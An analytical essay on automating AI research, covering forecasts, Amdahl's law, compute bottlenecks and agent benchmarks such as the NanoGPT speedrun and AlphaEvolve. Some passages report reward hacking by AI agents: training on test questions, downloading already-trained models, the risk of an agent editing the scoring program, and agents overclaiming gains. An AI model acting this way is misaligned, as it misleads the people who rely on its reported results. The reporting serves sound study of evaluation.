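The case for automation starts from the hours that researchers spend writing code and running experiments. Pachocki's experience is useful evidence because he was slow to adopt AI tools. A year before the interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he typed all his code by hand, without autocomplete. Experiments that used to take him a week of coding now take AI a weekend. He sells these tools, but he agrees with Tworek on this point despite having been on the other side of Tworek's dispute with OpenAI. How close such savings come to turning months into days depends on the steps that agents can't shorten, such as waiting for a model to train.

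If agents make experiments easy to run, people soon have more results than they can check. Suppose agents try 1,000 changes to the names model and ten of them improve it. A test that catches 80% of real improvements and wrongly approves 1% of useless changes will approve eight good changes and about ten useless ones. More than half of the approved changes are then useless, even though the test is right about 99% of the time.

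Luck of this kind is fairly easy to remove. Rerunning the 18 successful changes from new random starting points would leave about six of the good ideas and probably none of the bad ones. A flaw in the test itself is harder to remove, because every repetition has the same flaw. The Information described an example in its report from the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. Researchers had asked AI agents to improve four open-source models in areas such as mathematics, code and medicine. Some agents trained the models on the test questions, and others downloaded models that someone else had already trained.

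Tworek told AGI House that "the era of evals [evaluations] is done". Fixed tests helped for a while, but he now thinks the real test is deployment, where a system has to keep improving in real work. He said code was among the first serious uses of AI because correctness there is hard to fake. The conference results suggest that correctness is easier to fake in AI research, where an agent can raise a score without making a better model.

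Deployment is also a flawed test, because it is slow, users' needs change, and a company without a product has no users to learn from. Core Automation's best answer is that it can be its own user. If its agents set up experiments for its researchers every day, the researchers will notice when an agent's work turns out to be flawed. The company would learn a lot about its agents this way, but much less about whether a new architecture would work at a hundred times the size.

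### Full automation in two years

Two years from August 2026 is August 2028, five months after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher. Tworek's forecast is therefore ambitious but close to the plans of his former employer, which has its own reasons to sound confident. In a sign of progress, Palazzolo reported in July, in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*, that OpenAI's Noam Brown rated the model above most human interns. If he is right, OpenAI reached its September target of a system with an intern's abilities about two months early. But someone else usually chooses an intern's question and checks the answer, and a fully automated researcher would have to do both.

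Tworek has been too optimistic before. He used to think that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI. By January 2026 he thought AGI would also require continual learning and the ability to perceive images and sound, and he expected it by 2029. He deserves credit for changing his mind in public, but this also shows that a leading expert can miss a large obstacle until he reaches it.

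According to the longer summary of the Core Memory episode, Tworek criticised people who predict AGI within two years for relying on "a curve that I think is about to flatten". If he said this, his August forecast is a considerable shift, unless he thinks AI can automate AI research before it reaches AGI. But the same summary gives his own range for AGI as 2026 to 2029, which begins well within two years, so the quotation is too unreliable to show that he was inconsistent.

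A line at the top of AGI House's account raises a more serious difficulty: "There is no way to outsource your understanding." The newsletter doesn't name the speaker, but it was probably Tworek, since the line introduces the conversation with him and fits his concern with verification. If people must understand a result before a laboratory builds on it, research isn't fully automated and can go no faster than people can understand its results.

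One way to reconcile the two statements is to take "fully automated" to cover only producing and checking results, which makes the forecast less dramatic than it sounds. People would still need to understand the research well enough to choose its direction and decide when to trust the agents. This matches Sacra's description of Core Automation, in which human researchers choose the hypotheses and decide on architecture.

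Alternatively, a laboratory could rely on results that nobody there understands. A better optimiser lowers the loss whether or not anyone can explain why, and researchers already use many methods they cannot explain. Karpathy leans towards this approach. He told The Decoder that people have to remove themselves as the bottleneck, and that researchers at large laboratories trust their own intuition too much. Relying on such results would make a two-year forecast more plausible, but the company would depend entirely on its tests, which Tworek considers the weak point.

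### Whether current agents can find their replacement

Core Automation plans to use agents built with the current recipe to look for a better one. If those agents generalise poorly and can't learn from failure, they seem badly suited to research, where much of the work is new and most ideas fail. But if they can invent a new way of learning, the current recipe is less limited than Tworek says.

His best reply is that an inventor doesn't need the abilities of the invention. People built machines to multiply ten-digit numbers that they couldn't multiply in their heads. A new learning algorithm is a piece of code, and an agent with fixed weights can write it, run it on a small model and report the loss. The agents could also be useful long before they can do all the research alone, because people can supply the unusual ideas.

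Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects roughly that division of work to last. In a talk at the July conference, he argued that AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs, so researchers will spend more time on hypotheses and leave the experiments to AI. In the test of agents improving open-source models, the agents mostly chose conventional methods and did somewhat worse than people would, which gives his view some support. But Ben Rank, one of the researchers who ran the test, expected AI to match people at this kind of work by December. The mathematics results are also evidence against any general claim that AI can't be creative, since a brute-force search was unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample.

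Agents have also beaten people at improving existing training methods. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI competition in training very small language models, a research agent set seven records in about 22 days, while the best human entrant set three. The chief executive of the company that built the agent gave these figures in a talk published by Conffab. The agent read research papers and other entrants' work, tested ideas and submitted those that passed its own quality check. It had a clear score to improve and plenty of earlier solutions to build on.

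A counterexample settles a conjecture as soon as someone checks it, but a proposed replacement for the transformer still needs expensive tests on large models. A good method of continual learning might also look worse than ordinary training at first, so an agent that chooses methods by their scores would discard it.

Tworek complained that in large laboratories, 100 researchers who think the same thing are essentially one researcher. A thousand agents running on the same model, with similar instructions, could have the same problem. Core Automation could vary their instructions, use models from several developers and let its researchers propose the starting points, but it would have to check that the agents were exploring different ideas. The longer Core Memory summary quotes Tworek advising researchers to "run fewer experiments and think about them harder", which is hard to reconcile with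 a laboratory whose agents generate more ideas than people can read.

If agents built with current methods can fully automate AI research by August 2028, those methods can handle some of the most demanding intellectual work there is, and Tworek's criticism of them is much weaker. If full automation needs the new methods, then for the two-year forecast to hold, Core Automation or a competitor has to find them, train a large model with them and put it to work by the same date. Core Automation can start without knowing which is true because it has people choose the hypotheses and agents run the experiments.

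## How an automated research loop works and what limits its speed

Tworek expects agents to cut months of research to days, but if a researcher spends four weeks out of ten waiting for training runs, faster coding can shorten only the other six. A laboratory with Core Automation's budget also has to decide how many of its agents' ideas it can afford to test, and how to tell which apparent successes are real.

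### Testing a new optimiser

In March 2026 Karpathy released a minimal automated research loop called autoresearch. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, it gives an agent a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, and the training code for a small language model. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes how the agent changes the code, runs an experiment of fixed length, keeps or discards the change depending on the result, and repeats the process overnight without supervision. In the version that *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) adopted, each experiment lasts 300 seconds on an Nvidia H100 and ends with one score on text that the model did not train on. An agent could run at most 96 such experiments in an eight-hour night.

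To replace the optimiser for its large models, a laboratory would need a longer version of this loop. Most developers have used the AdamW optimiser, and researchers have proposed many alternatives. An agent can read the papers, list the candidates and suggest changes of its own. A person still decides that the optimiser is worth working on and sets the rule for success, for example that a replacement must reach a lower loss without making training more than 25% slower. This step fails if the agent offers only small variations on known methods, or if the rule rewards something the laboratory doesn't need.

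The agent then writes the code for each candidate. Automatic checks can catch many crashes before a full run starts, as they did in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026). People have to prevent the agent from editing the scoring program, because it could otherwise report a lower loss without improving the training.

A program can run without crashing and still implement an idea poorly. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several independent programs for the same idea, across 31 classification tasks. Programs selected for their high scores beat fresh programs for the same idea by about 0.4 percentage points. The effect was small, and for one of the two kinds of agent it may have come largely from a single task. But rival optimisers often differ by small margins too, so a laboratory that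 drops an idea after one attempt may be doing so only because the program was poor.

Next, the agent trains small models with each candidate. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to choose among nine optimisers using four simulated GPUs, which replayed the timing and results of real training runs. It was clear within half an hour that eight of the nine could not meet the rule for adoption. A careful engineer would have stopped those runs and finished in 4 hours. Opus trained every candidate to the end, a total of 50 runs, and took 19 hours to reach the right answer. The text it generated cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520.

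Across eight models and nine tasks, agents used only 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer. Another 22% went to unnecessary runs, and the GPUs sat idle for the remaining 26%. The team had picked tasks on which agents waste time, so ordinary research may waste less. Telling the agents to hurry or to keep every GPU busy did not solve the problem. Over 80% of the extra time disappeared when the agent wrote down in advance which early results would make other runs unnecessary, and ordinary software then carried out the plan. Until laboratories build such controls into their agents, a person has to set the budget and the stopping rules.

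Once the runs finish, the agent reads the scores and decides what to build on. Training runs that differ only in their seed, which sets the random starting weights, end with slightly different losses, so a small gain may be luck. In one training task in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents announced improvements several times more often than they achieved them, and 60% of their follow-up experiments (194 of 324) built on a gain that was not real. People are still better at this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at designing experiments. The strongest experts began by measuring the spread between otherwise identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

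The last step is to repeat the comparison on larger models. Agents can launch and monitor these runs, but a person usually has to approve the cost. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how a promising result can fade at this stage. Researchers had claimed that many optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. The team tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally carefully and trained models of four sizes. The best rivals were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Part of the advantage claimed earlier came from poorly tuned baselines, since adjusting a single setting in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed.

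Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training. Stopping a run early is therefore risky when a researcher is guessing from the first part of a curve, though it is safe when a fixed rule has already settled the answer, as in the ComputeWise example. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another careful comparison, tested 11 methods and ranked some of them differently than Wen and colleagues did. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how much data each model processed between weight updates.

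Small-scale gains sometimes carry over to larger models. According to an online lesson, *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, autoresearch improved its small model over 126 experiments, and the same changes then cut the training time of a model with twice as many layers by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That gain is useful, but a model that trains in two hours is still tiny by commercial standards.

### Amdahl's law

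In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose the optimiser project takes a person ten weeks, and agents make the coding ten times faster and the analysis five times faster. The last column of the table assumes the agents also use GPUs half as efficiently as the person does.

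| Activity | Weeks without agents | Weeks with agents | Weeks with agents that waste compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Waiting for compute | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Analysis | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

Agents that are far better at coding and analysis make the project only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the project would still take six weeks. Agents can also lose the time they save on coding by running experiments badly. In ComputeWise, one run in four took at least twice as long as a careful schedule.

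Tworek's "months to days" roughly means cutting a ten-week project to three and a half days, a twentyfold speed-up. Less than 5% of the original time could stay unaccelerated, but waiting for compute takes up 40% of it. Core Automation would therefore have to shorten the experiments themselves by using smaller models, stopping failing runs early or spreading each run over more GPUs.

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including OpenAI's Pachocki. A laboratory can avoid some of these runs by improving a model it has already trained, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. It may not help Core Automation much, because a new architecture usually requires training a new model.

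### Running experiments in parallel

Amdahl's law describes how soon one project finishes, but a laboratory can also run many projects at once. In the example, a researcher working alone spends six weeks on ideas, coding and analysis. With agents, this work takes two and a half weeks. If the researcher starts another project whenever one is waiting for compute, they can complete 2.4 times as many projects a year with 2.4 times as much compute, even though each project still takes six and a half weeks.

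A laboratory that runs all its experiments at once can't use the results of some to choose the others. Suppose that possible changes to a training recipe have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of one point, and that tests measure them perfectly. If the laboratory tries 1,000 changes at once and keeps the best one, it gains about 3.2 points. If it tries 100, builds the best one into the recipe and does this ten times, it gains about 2.5 points a round, or 25 in total, from the same number of experiments. Combining several winners from the large batch would narrow the gap, and good changes usually become harder to find as the recipe improves, but ten rounds would still gain much more than one.

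Jaffe and Sherburn also distinguish between a longer run, which allows more rounds of learning from results, and a bigger cluster, which allows only more experiments in each round.

Coordination also limits the loop's speed. The economist Phil Trammell compares research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but two teams that discover the same algorithm are no more useful than one. Extra agents help only if the laboratory can give them different work and combine what they find. Agents have an advantage over human researchers because they can share code and full logs instantly, but copies of one model tend to have the same biases.

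Trammell thinks ways of dividing research among agents will improve, but perhaps more slowly than the number of agents grows. Researchers could measure this by giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem and noting when extra agents mostly repeat work.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs can produce. For AI research, let *L* be labour, which includes people and agents, *K* the compute for experiments, and *R* the rate of progress:

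*R* = (*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labour, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs add up, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is below zero, each input limits how much the other can raise output.

If *a* = 0.5, ρ = −1 and *K* = 1, the formula becomes *R* = 2*L*/(*L* + 1). When *L* = 1, progress runs at its normal speed of 1. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.8, and 1,000 times raises it to just under 2. Unlimited labour can therefore at most double the rate of progress. Doubling the compute would raise this limit from 2 to 4.

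The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ, as the table shows for *a* = 0.5 and fixed compute.

| ρ | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | None |

If a laboratory multiplies its labour by ten, the choice of ρ changes the answer by less than a factor of two, but it affects predictions about millions of AI researchers much more.

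Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports estimates of ρ from other industries that range from −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, had used a figure of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that automated research would soon run short of compute. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. It argues that manufacturing data captures the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter or faster, and that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. It also considers the lower ceilings implausible because unlimited brilliant researchers could find many ways to get more out of each experiment, which is a reasonable intuition but has no data behind it.

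In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) instead used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift towards compute would suggest that compute can easily replace labour. They expressed the result as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, adding labour can raise research output without limit, but if it is below 1, compute becomes a bottleneck.

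The first calculation gave 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other. The second used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models instead of raw compute, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

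The two results differ because compute became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. The cost of an experiment at their scale therefore rose faster than wages. Which result is right depends on whether researchers need experiments that large. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux of the debate.

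Forethought argues that algorithms can improve without many experiments near the size of the largest models. The number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, it says, and algorithms kept improving anyway. However, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of that improvement may have come from a few innovations that help more as models get larger, so small experiments could miss the next one. Small experiments can also make an innovation look more useful than it is for large models, as happened with the optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested.

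Whitfill and Wu's data is also weak. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training every year. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on work other than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

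Newer work hasn't settled the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) call for experiments because the existing data is unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, or using agents in place of people to make this cheaper. Core Automation could run the agent version on its own research and would learn how to divide its budget.

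Small experiments already show that both judgement and compute matter. In TasteVal, the best model matched the human experts' scores with less than half the GPU time, so good judgement can replace some compute. But *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when a Codex agent was moved to faster GPUs, an AI reviewer's score for its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent was limited by the quality of its experiments, which more compute could not fix.

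Core Automation also hopes that better algorithms will produce better agents, which will then speed up the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, though it has been rising. If compute is a hard bottleneck, the increase per point will eventually fall again, however good the agents become.

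### What $50 million buys

Core Automation is known to have raised $100 million. Half of that would buy about 17 million GPU-hours at an assumed price of $3 an hour. It would buy 20 million at the $2.50 Jaffe and Sherburn used for an H100, but only about 7 million at the roughly $6.80 implied by the costs in ComputeWise.

Seventeen million GPU-hours would cover about 17,000 trials of 1,000 GPU-hours, each of which might use eight GPUs for five days. The same total could instead cover just 17 trials of a million GPU-hours, each using 1,000 GPUs for six weeks. The company could therefore test many ideas on small models but very few at large scale.

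A sensible plan would combine the two. For example, the company could test 5,000 ideas at 1,000 GPU-hours each, the best 50 at 100,000 and the best six at a million. That totals 16 million GPU-hours, or $48 million. The plan depends on results in small trials predicting results in large ones. An architecture whose advantage appeared only at a million GPU-hours would probably drop out in the first round.

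Agents that waste compute would further reduce the amount available for useful work. If only 52% of GPU time went to necessary work, as in ComputeWise, that would be about 9 million of the 17 million hours.

The agents can also be expensive. Opus's text cost $2 in the optimiser task, less than 1% of the total. In TasteVal, however, a run with the best model cost $282 on average, and at most $100 of that went on GPU time. Most of the rest paid for AI models to think about experiments, write the code and check one another's work. Spending more on thought than on GPUs can make sense if it avoids enough bad experiments. In a million-hour trial, even a very long deliberation costs little compared with the $3 million run.

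### Telling real improvements from luck

When agents test thousands of ideas, some worthless ones will look good by chance. Suppose they try 1,000 changes to an optimiser and all of them are worthless. Their scores will still vary at random around the baseline, and if the variation follows a bell curve, the best will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than the baseline. A single worthless change would do that well only about once in 1,500 tests, so a researcher who saw only the winner would have good reason to believe in it, even though such a result is expected from 1,000 tests.

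The apparent gain grows slowly with the number of attempts. It is about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of ten, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 4 for the best of 17,000. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect, on real data, of training the same model from several seeds and reporting only the best score. Choosing from 10 seeds inflated a standard measure of accuracy by 0.016 on average, and choosing from 100 inflated it by 0.026. The second figure is 1.6 times the first, which is the ratio expected from a bell curve. The inflation almost disappeared on data sets with at least 5,000 examples, because larger tests are less noisy.

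Luck on this scale can hide real progress. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents ran 75 experiments on Karpathy's set-up and kept seven improvements, after confirming each on several seeds. Together, the seven improvements lowered the model's error score by 0.017, or about 0.0024 each. Scores varied randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. With that much noise, the best of 1,000 worthless changes would appear to lower the score by 0.0032, more than the average real improvement did.

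The remedy is to retest the winners and ignore their original scores. Averaging several runs divides the noise by the square root of the number of runs. Suppose a laboratory takes the top 20 of its 1,000 worthless changes and runs each with ten new seeds. The best of the 20 will look only about 0.6 standard deviations better than the baseline. These 200 extra runs, at 1,000 GPU-hours each, would cost $600,000. Running all 1,000 changes with ten seeds from the start would take 9,000 extra runs and cost $27 million, over half the compute budget, and the best would still look one standard deviation better by chance.

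The method that uses fewer runs misses more real improvements. A change has to score about two standard deviations above the baseline to reach the top 20, and a change with a true benefit of one standard deviation has only a 15% chance of scoring that high on a single run. A laboratory looking for many small gains therefore needs more repeats early on, while one looking for a few large gains can use a strict cutoff. Core Automation's stated aims put it in the second group.

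The laboratory also needs a held-out test that plays no part in choosing between ideas, because new seeds don't help if the agents have adapted their ideas to the quirks of one set of test questions. In TasteVal, for example, the model designing the experiments sees scores on one set of data, and its final result comes from another set that it never sees. Researchers can't use the held-out data for training, and the data becomes less independent each time they use it to make a decision.

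A larger test also makes selection more reliable. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), an AI system repeatedly revised its own instructions for two text-classification tasks. Choosing revisions with 256 test examples instead of 16 reduced the overstatement of its gains by about 13 percentage points on each task, but the reduction was statistically clear on only one.

This adaptation to a test, which researchers call overfitting, may be less common than the theory suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) found that research agents usually made real progress, perhaps because they stuck to short lists of familiar methods. The exception came when the researchers gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, those agents scored more than 10% better on that data than on data they had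 not seen. Keeping agents away from the test data is much cheaper than repeating thousands of experiments.

None of these checks can establish that a result from a small model holds for a large one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, which reduces the number of large trials they need. But Core Automation wants to show that a new architecture scales better than the transformer, so it will eventually have to test that on large models. If it ran each design three times, at a million GPU-hours per run, its 17 trials would cover five designs. One would have to be a transformer for comparison, so it could test four new architectures, however many its agents proposed.

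## Controlled tests of AI agents doing AI research

Core Automation would have enough compute for only a few large trials, so it would rely on its agents to find ideas worth testing at that scale. Researchers have measured how well agents do such work by giving them AI research tasks with fixed budgets and comparing their results with people's.

### The early benchmarks and their successors

Much of the early evidence came from three benchmarks. RE-Bench gave agents seven research-engineering problems and compared their results with those of human experts working under time limits. MLE-bench tested agents on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. PaperBench tested whether agents could replicate published AI research.

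METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports that agents did better than people on RE-Bench and PaperBench with small budgets and worse with large ones. In METR's account, an agent quickly finds the improvements it can, after which more time helps little, while people can still find others. A second run of the same agent mostly finds the same improvements, so it doesn't double the gain.

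Agents now do well on MLE-bench, which is made up of Kaggle competitions. A news digest, *Agentic & self-improvement advances*, reports that ML-Master 2.0 scored 56.44%. If the digest uses the benchmark's usual measure, the system won medals in more than half of the competitions. But each competition supplies a question, a data set and a scoring rule, all of which a researcher has to find.

The benchmarks of 2026 are closer to the work of an AI laboratory. PostTrainBench, from Ben Rank's team, gives agents a fixed time to improve small pretrained language models. MLS-Bench tests whether they can improve a known method by editing a small part of its code, and compares the results with those of human experts. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents build agents; in *ARE-bench* (2026), they work in real researchers' sessions; and in *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), they reproduce results from several sciences.

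Developers also run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has agents speed up the training of a model on CPUs alone. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a public training contest, using one H100 GPU for less than a day. Both descriptions come from *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 report by Prime Intellect, an AI company that has done far longer runs of the same contest. Agents have compared best with people on small budgets, so short tests like these are weak evidence of how agents would do in a research programme lasting months.

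### The NanoGPT speedrun

OpenAI used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, according to an analysis METR (2026) published in April. Every record comes with its code, so researchers can start an agent from any record and compare its progress with what people did next.

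*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled to reimplement known improvements, even with detailed hints. By March 2026, however, four of the official records credited an agent alongside a human contributor. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but the same was true of many recent human records.

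In July METR compared the cost of progress by agents and by people. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that people need roughly $2,500 of labour to make the training 1% faster. METR then ran six agents from a March 2026 record and looked for the amount of spending at which an agent and a person would have made equal progress. For the best agents this was at most about $3,000, enough for a person to make the training 1.2% faster. Above that amount, the same money would have produced more progress if spent on human labour. The human cost is a rough estimate and METR's agents used compute inefficiently, but METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would have led to much larger gains.

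Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a longer test, in which two agents had two weeks to work on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. An agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the compute would have cost about $42,000.

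The agents had plenty of help. They built on optimisers that people published during the same weeks, and staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

In August, Prime Intellect removed the agents' internet access and compared 18 models over 153 runs, each with eight H200 GPUs. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss, and the best human entry needed 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to run its program with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The table gives the best result for some of the models.

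| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human entry closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 removed 564 of the 690 steps that separated the starting program from the human entry, without seeing anyone else's code during the run. It had more time than the other models, but it and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models on equal budgets. Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model, so these figures are closer to each model's best performance than to its usual one.

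Almost every model found the same winning ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a bad result on one seed, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger ones repeated borderline results on three seeds and returned to failed ideas when the rest of the training recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made training worse individually but improved it together.

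The results for GPT-5.5 suggest how much agents gain from other people's work. It reached 2,950 steps in May, when it had access to human entries, and 3,234 in August, a worse result, when it worked on its own. It also had much less time in August, so isolation may not fully explain the difference.

Intology's NanoGPT-Bench also tested agents without internet access, giving them about 2.7 days on eight H100s. According to Prime Intellect, they matched less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. This share depends on the model, the time allowed and the starting point, so Fable 5's 82% is not a general measure of its research ability.

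### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch is much simpler. Garry's List describes its three files. One prepares the data and never changes. Another, about 630 lines long, contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may rewrite any of it. In the third, a person explains in plain English how the agent should do its research. The agent keeps a change only if it lowers the loss, so each experiment builds on the best version so far.

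Fortune (2026) reported that in Karpathy's best-known trial, the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. These produced the 11% cut in a larger model's training time. The online lesson that described the same cut listed 126 experiments, a figure that probably comes from a shorter run.

Most of the known changes are adjustments to settings. Garry's List shows part of the log of another run, in which the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. The agent halved the amount of text the model processed between weight updates, raised some learning rates and shortened the span of earlier text available to some attention layers. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026), Karpathy said the agent had also found that he had forgotten to apply weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, to one part of the model.

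Karpathy has trained models for two decades and thought he had already tuned this one fairly well, so the agent's success surprised him. The result is only a loose comparison with human ability, because he didn't spend another two days tuning the model by hand. A conventional program that searches through settings might also have found some of the same improvements.

The only evidence that the gains hold at larger scale comes from that larger model, which had 24 layers instead of 12, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Karpathy expects large laboratories to do much the same, letting agents explore on small models and then extrapolating to large ones. He also said the method works only where a program can measure success. His example of a perfect fit was speeding up a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a GPU, without changing its behaviour.

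### AlphaEvolve and later systems

Google DeepMind had been doing this kind of work since at least May 2025, when it announced AlphaEvolve. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. Google Cloud explains that Gemini models then propose changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which versions to combine and change again. Unlike Autoresearch, which builds on a single best program, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, so a lower-scoring version can still contribute later.

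AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the change made the multiplication kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving is smaller because the kernel is only part of training (Amdahl's law). A 23% speed-up saves about 19% of the kernel's running time, so a 1% overall saving implies that the kernel takes up about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also made one implementation of attention up to 32.5% faster, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources by scheduling tasks better. Google DeepMind said that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

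Google measured the reduction in training time on Gemini itself, so the gain held at full scale. But there was little reason to expect it to shrink with size, because a faster kernel does the same calculation in less time and doesn't change how the model learns. The advantage of a new optimiser, which does change how the model learns, can shrink at larger scales.

AlphaEvolve is now in regular use at Google and among its customers. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, announced its general release on Google's cloud service. daily.dev reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of a transformer. The gain may be that large partly because Klarna's original code had a lot of room for improvement.

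The strongest later system, judged by the range of its results, comes from Recursive SI, a company led by the AI researcher Richard Socher. In June 2026, Smol AI reported that Recursive SI's automated discovery system had achieved the best results on the NanoGPT speedrun, Karpathy's autoresearch task and Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench benchmark. One system can therefore do well on several optimisation problems, though people had already chosen how to measure success on each.

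### When agents write whole papers

Some developers have automated research from the idea to the finished paper. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted at ACL 2025, a major language-research conference, although people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers.

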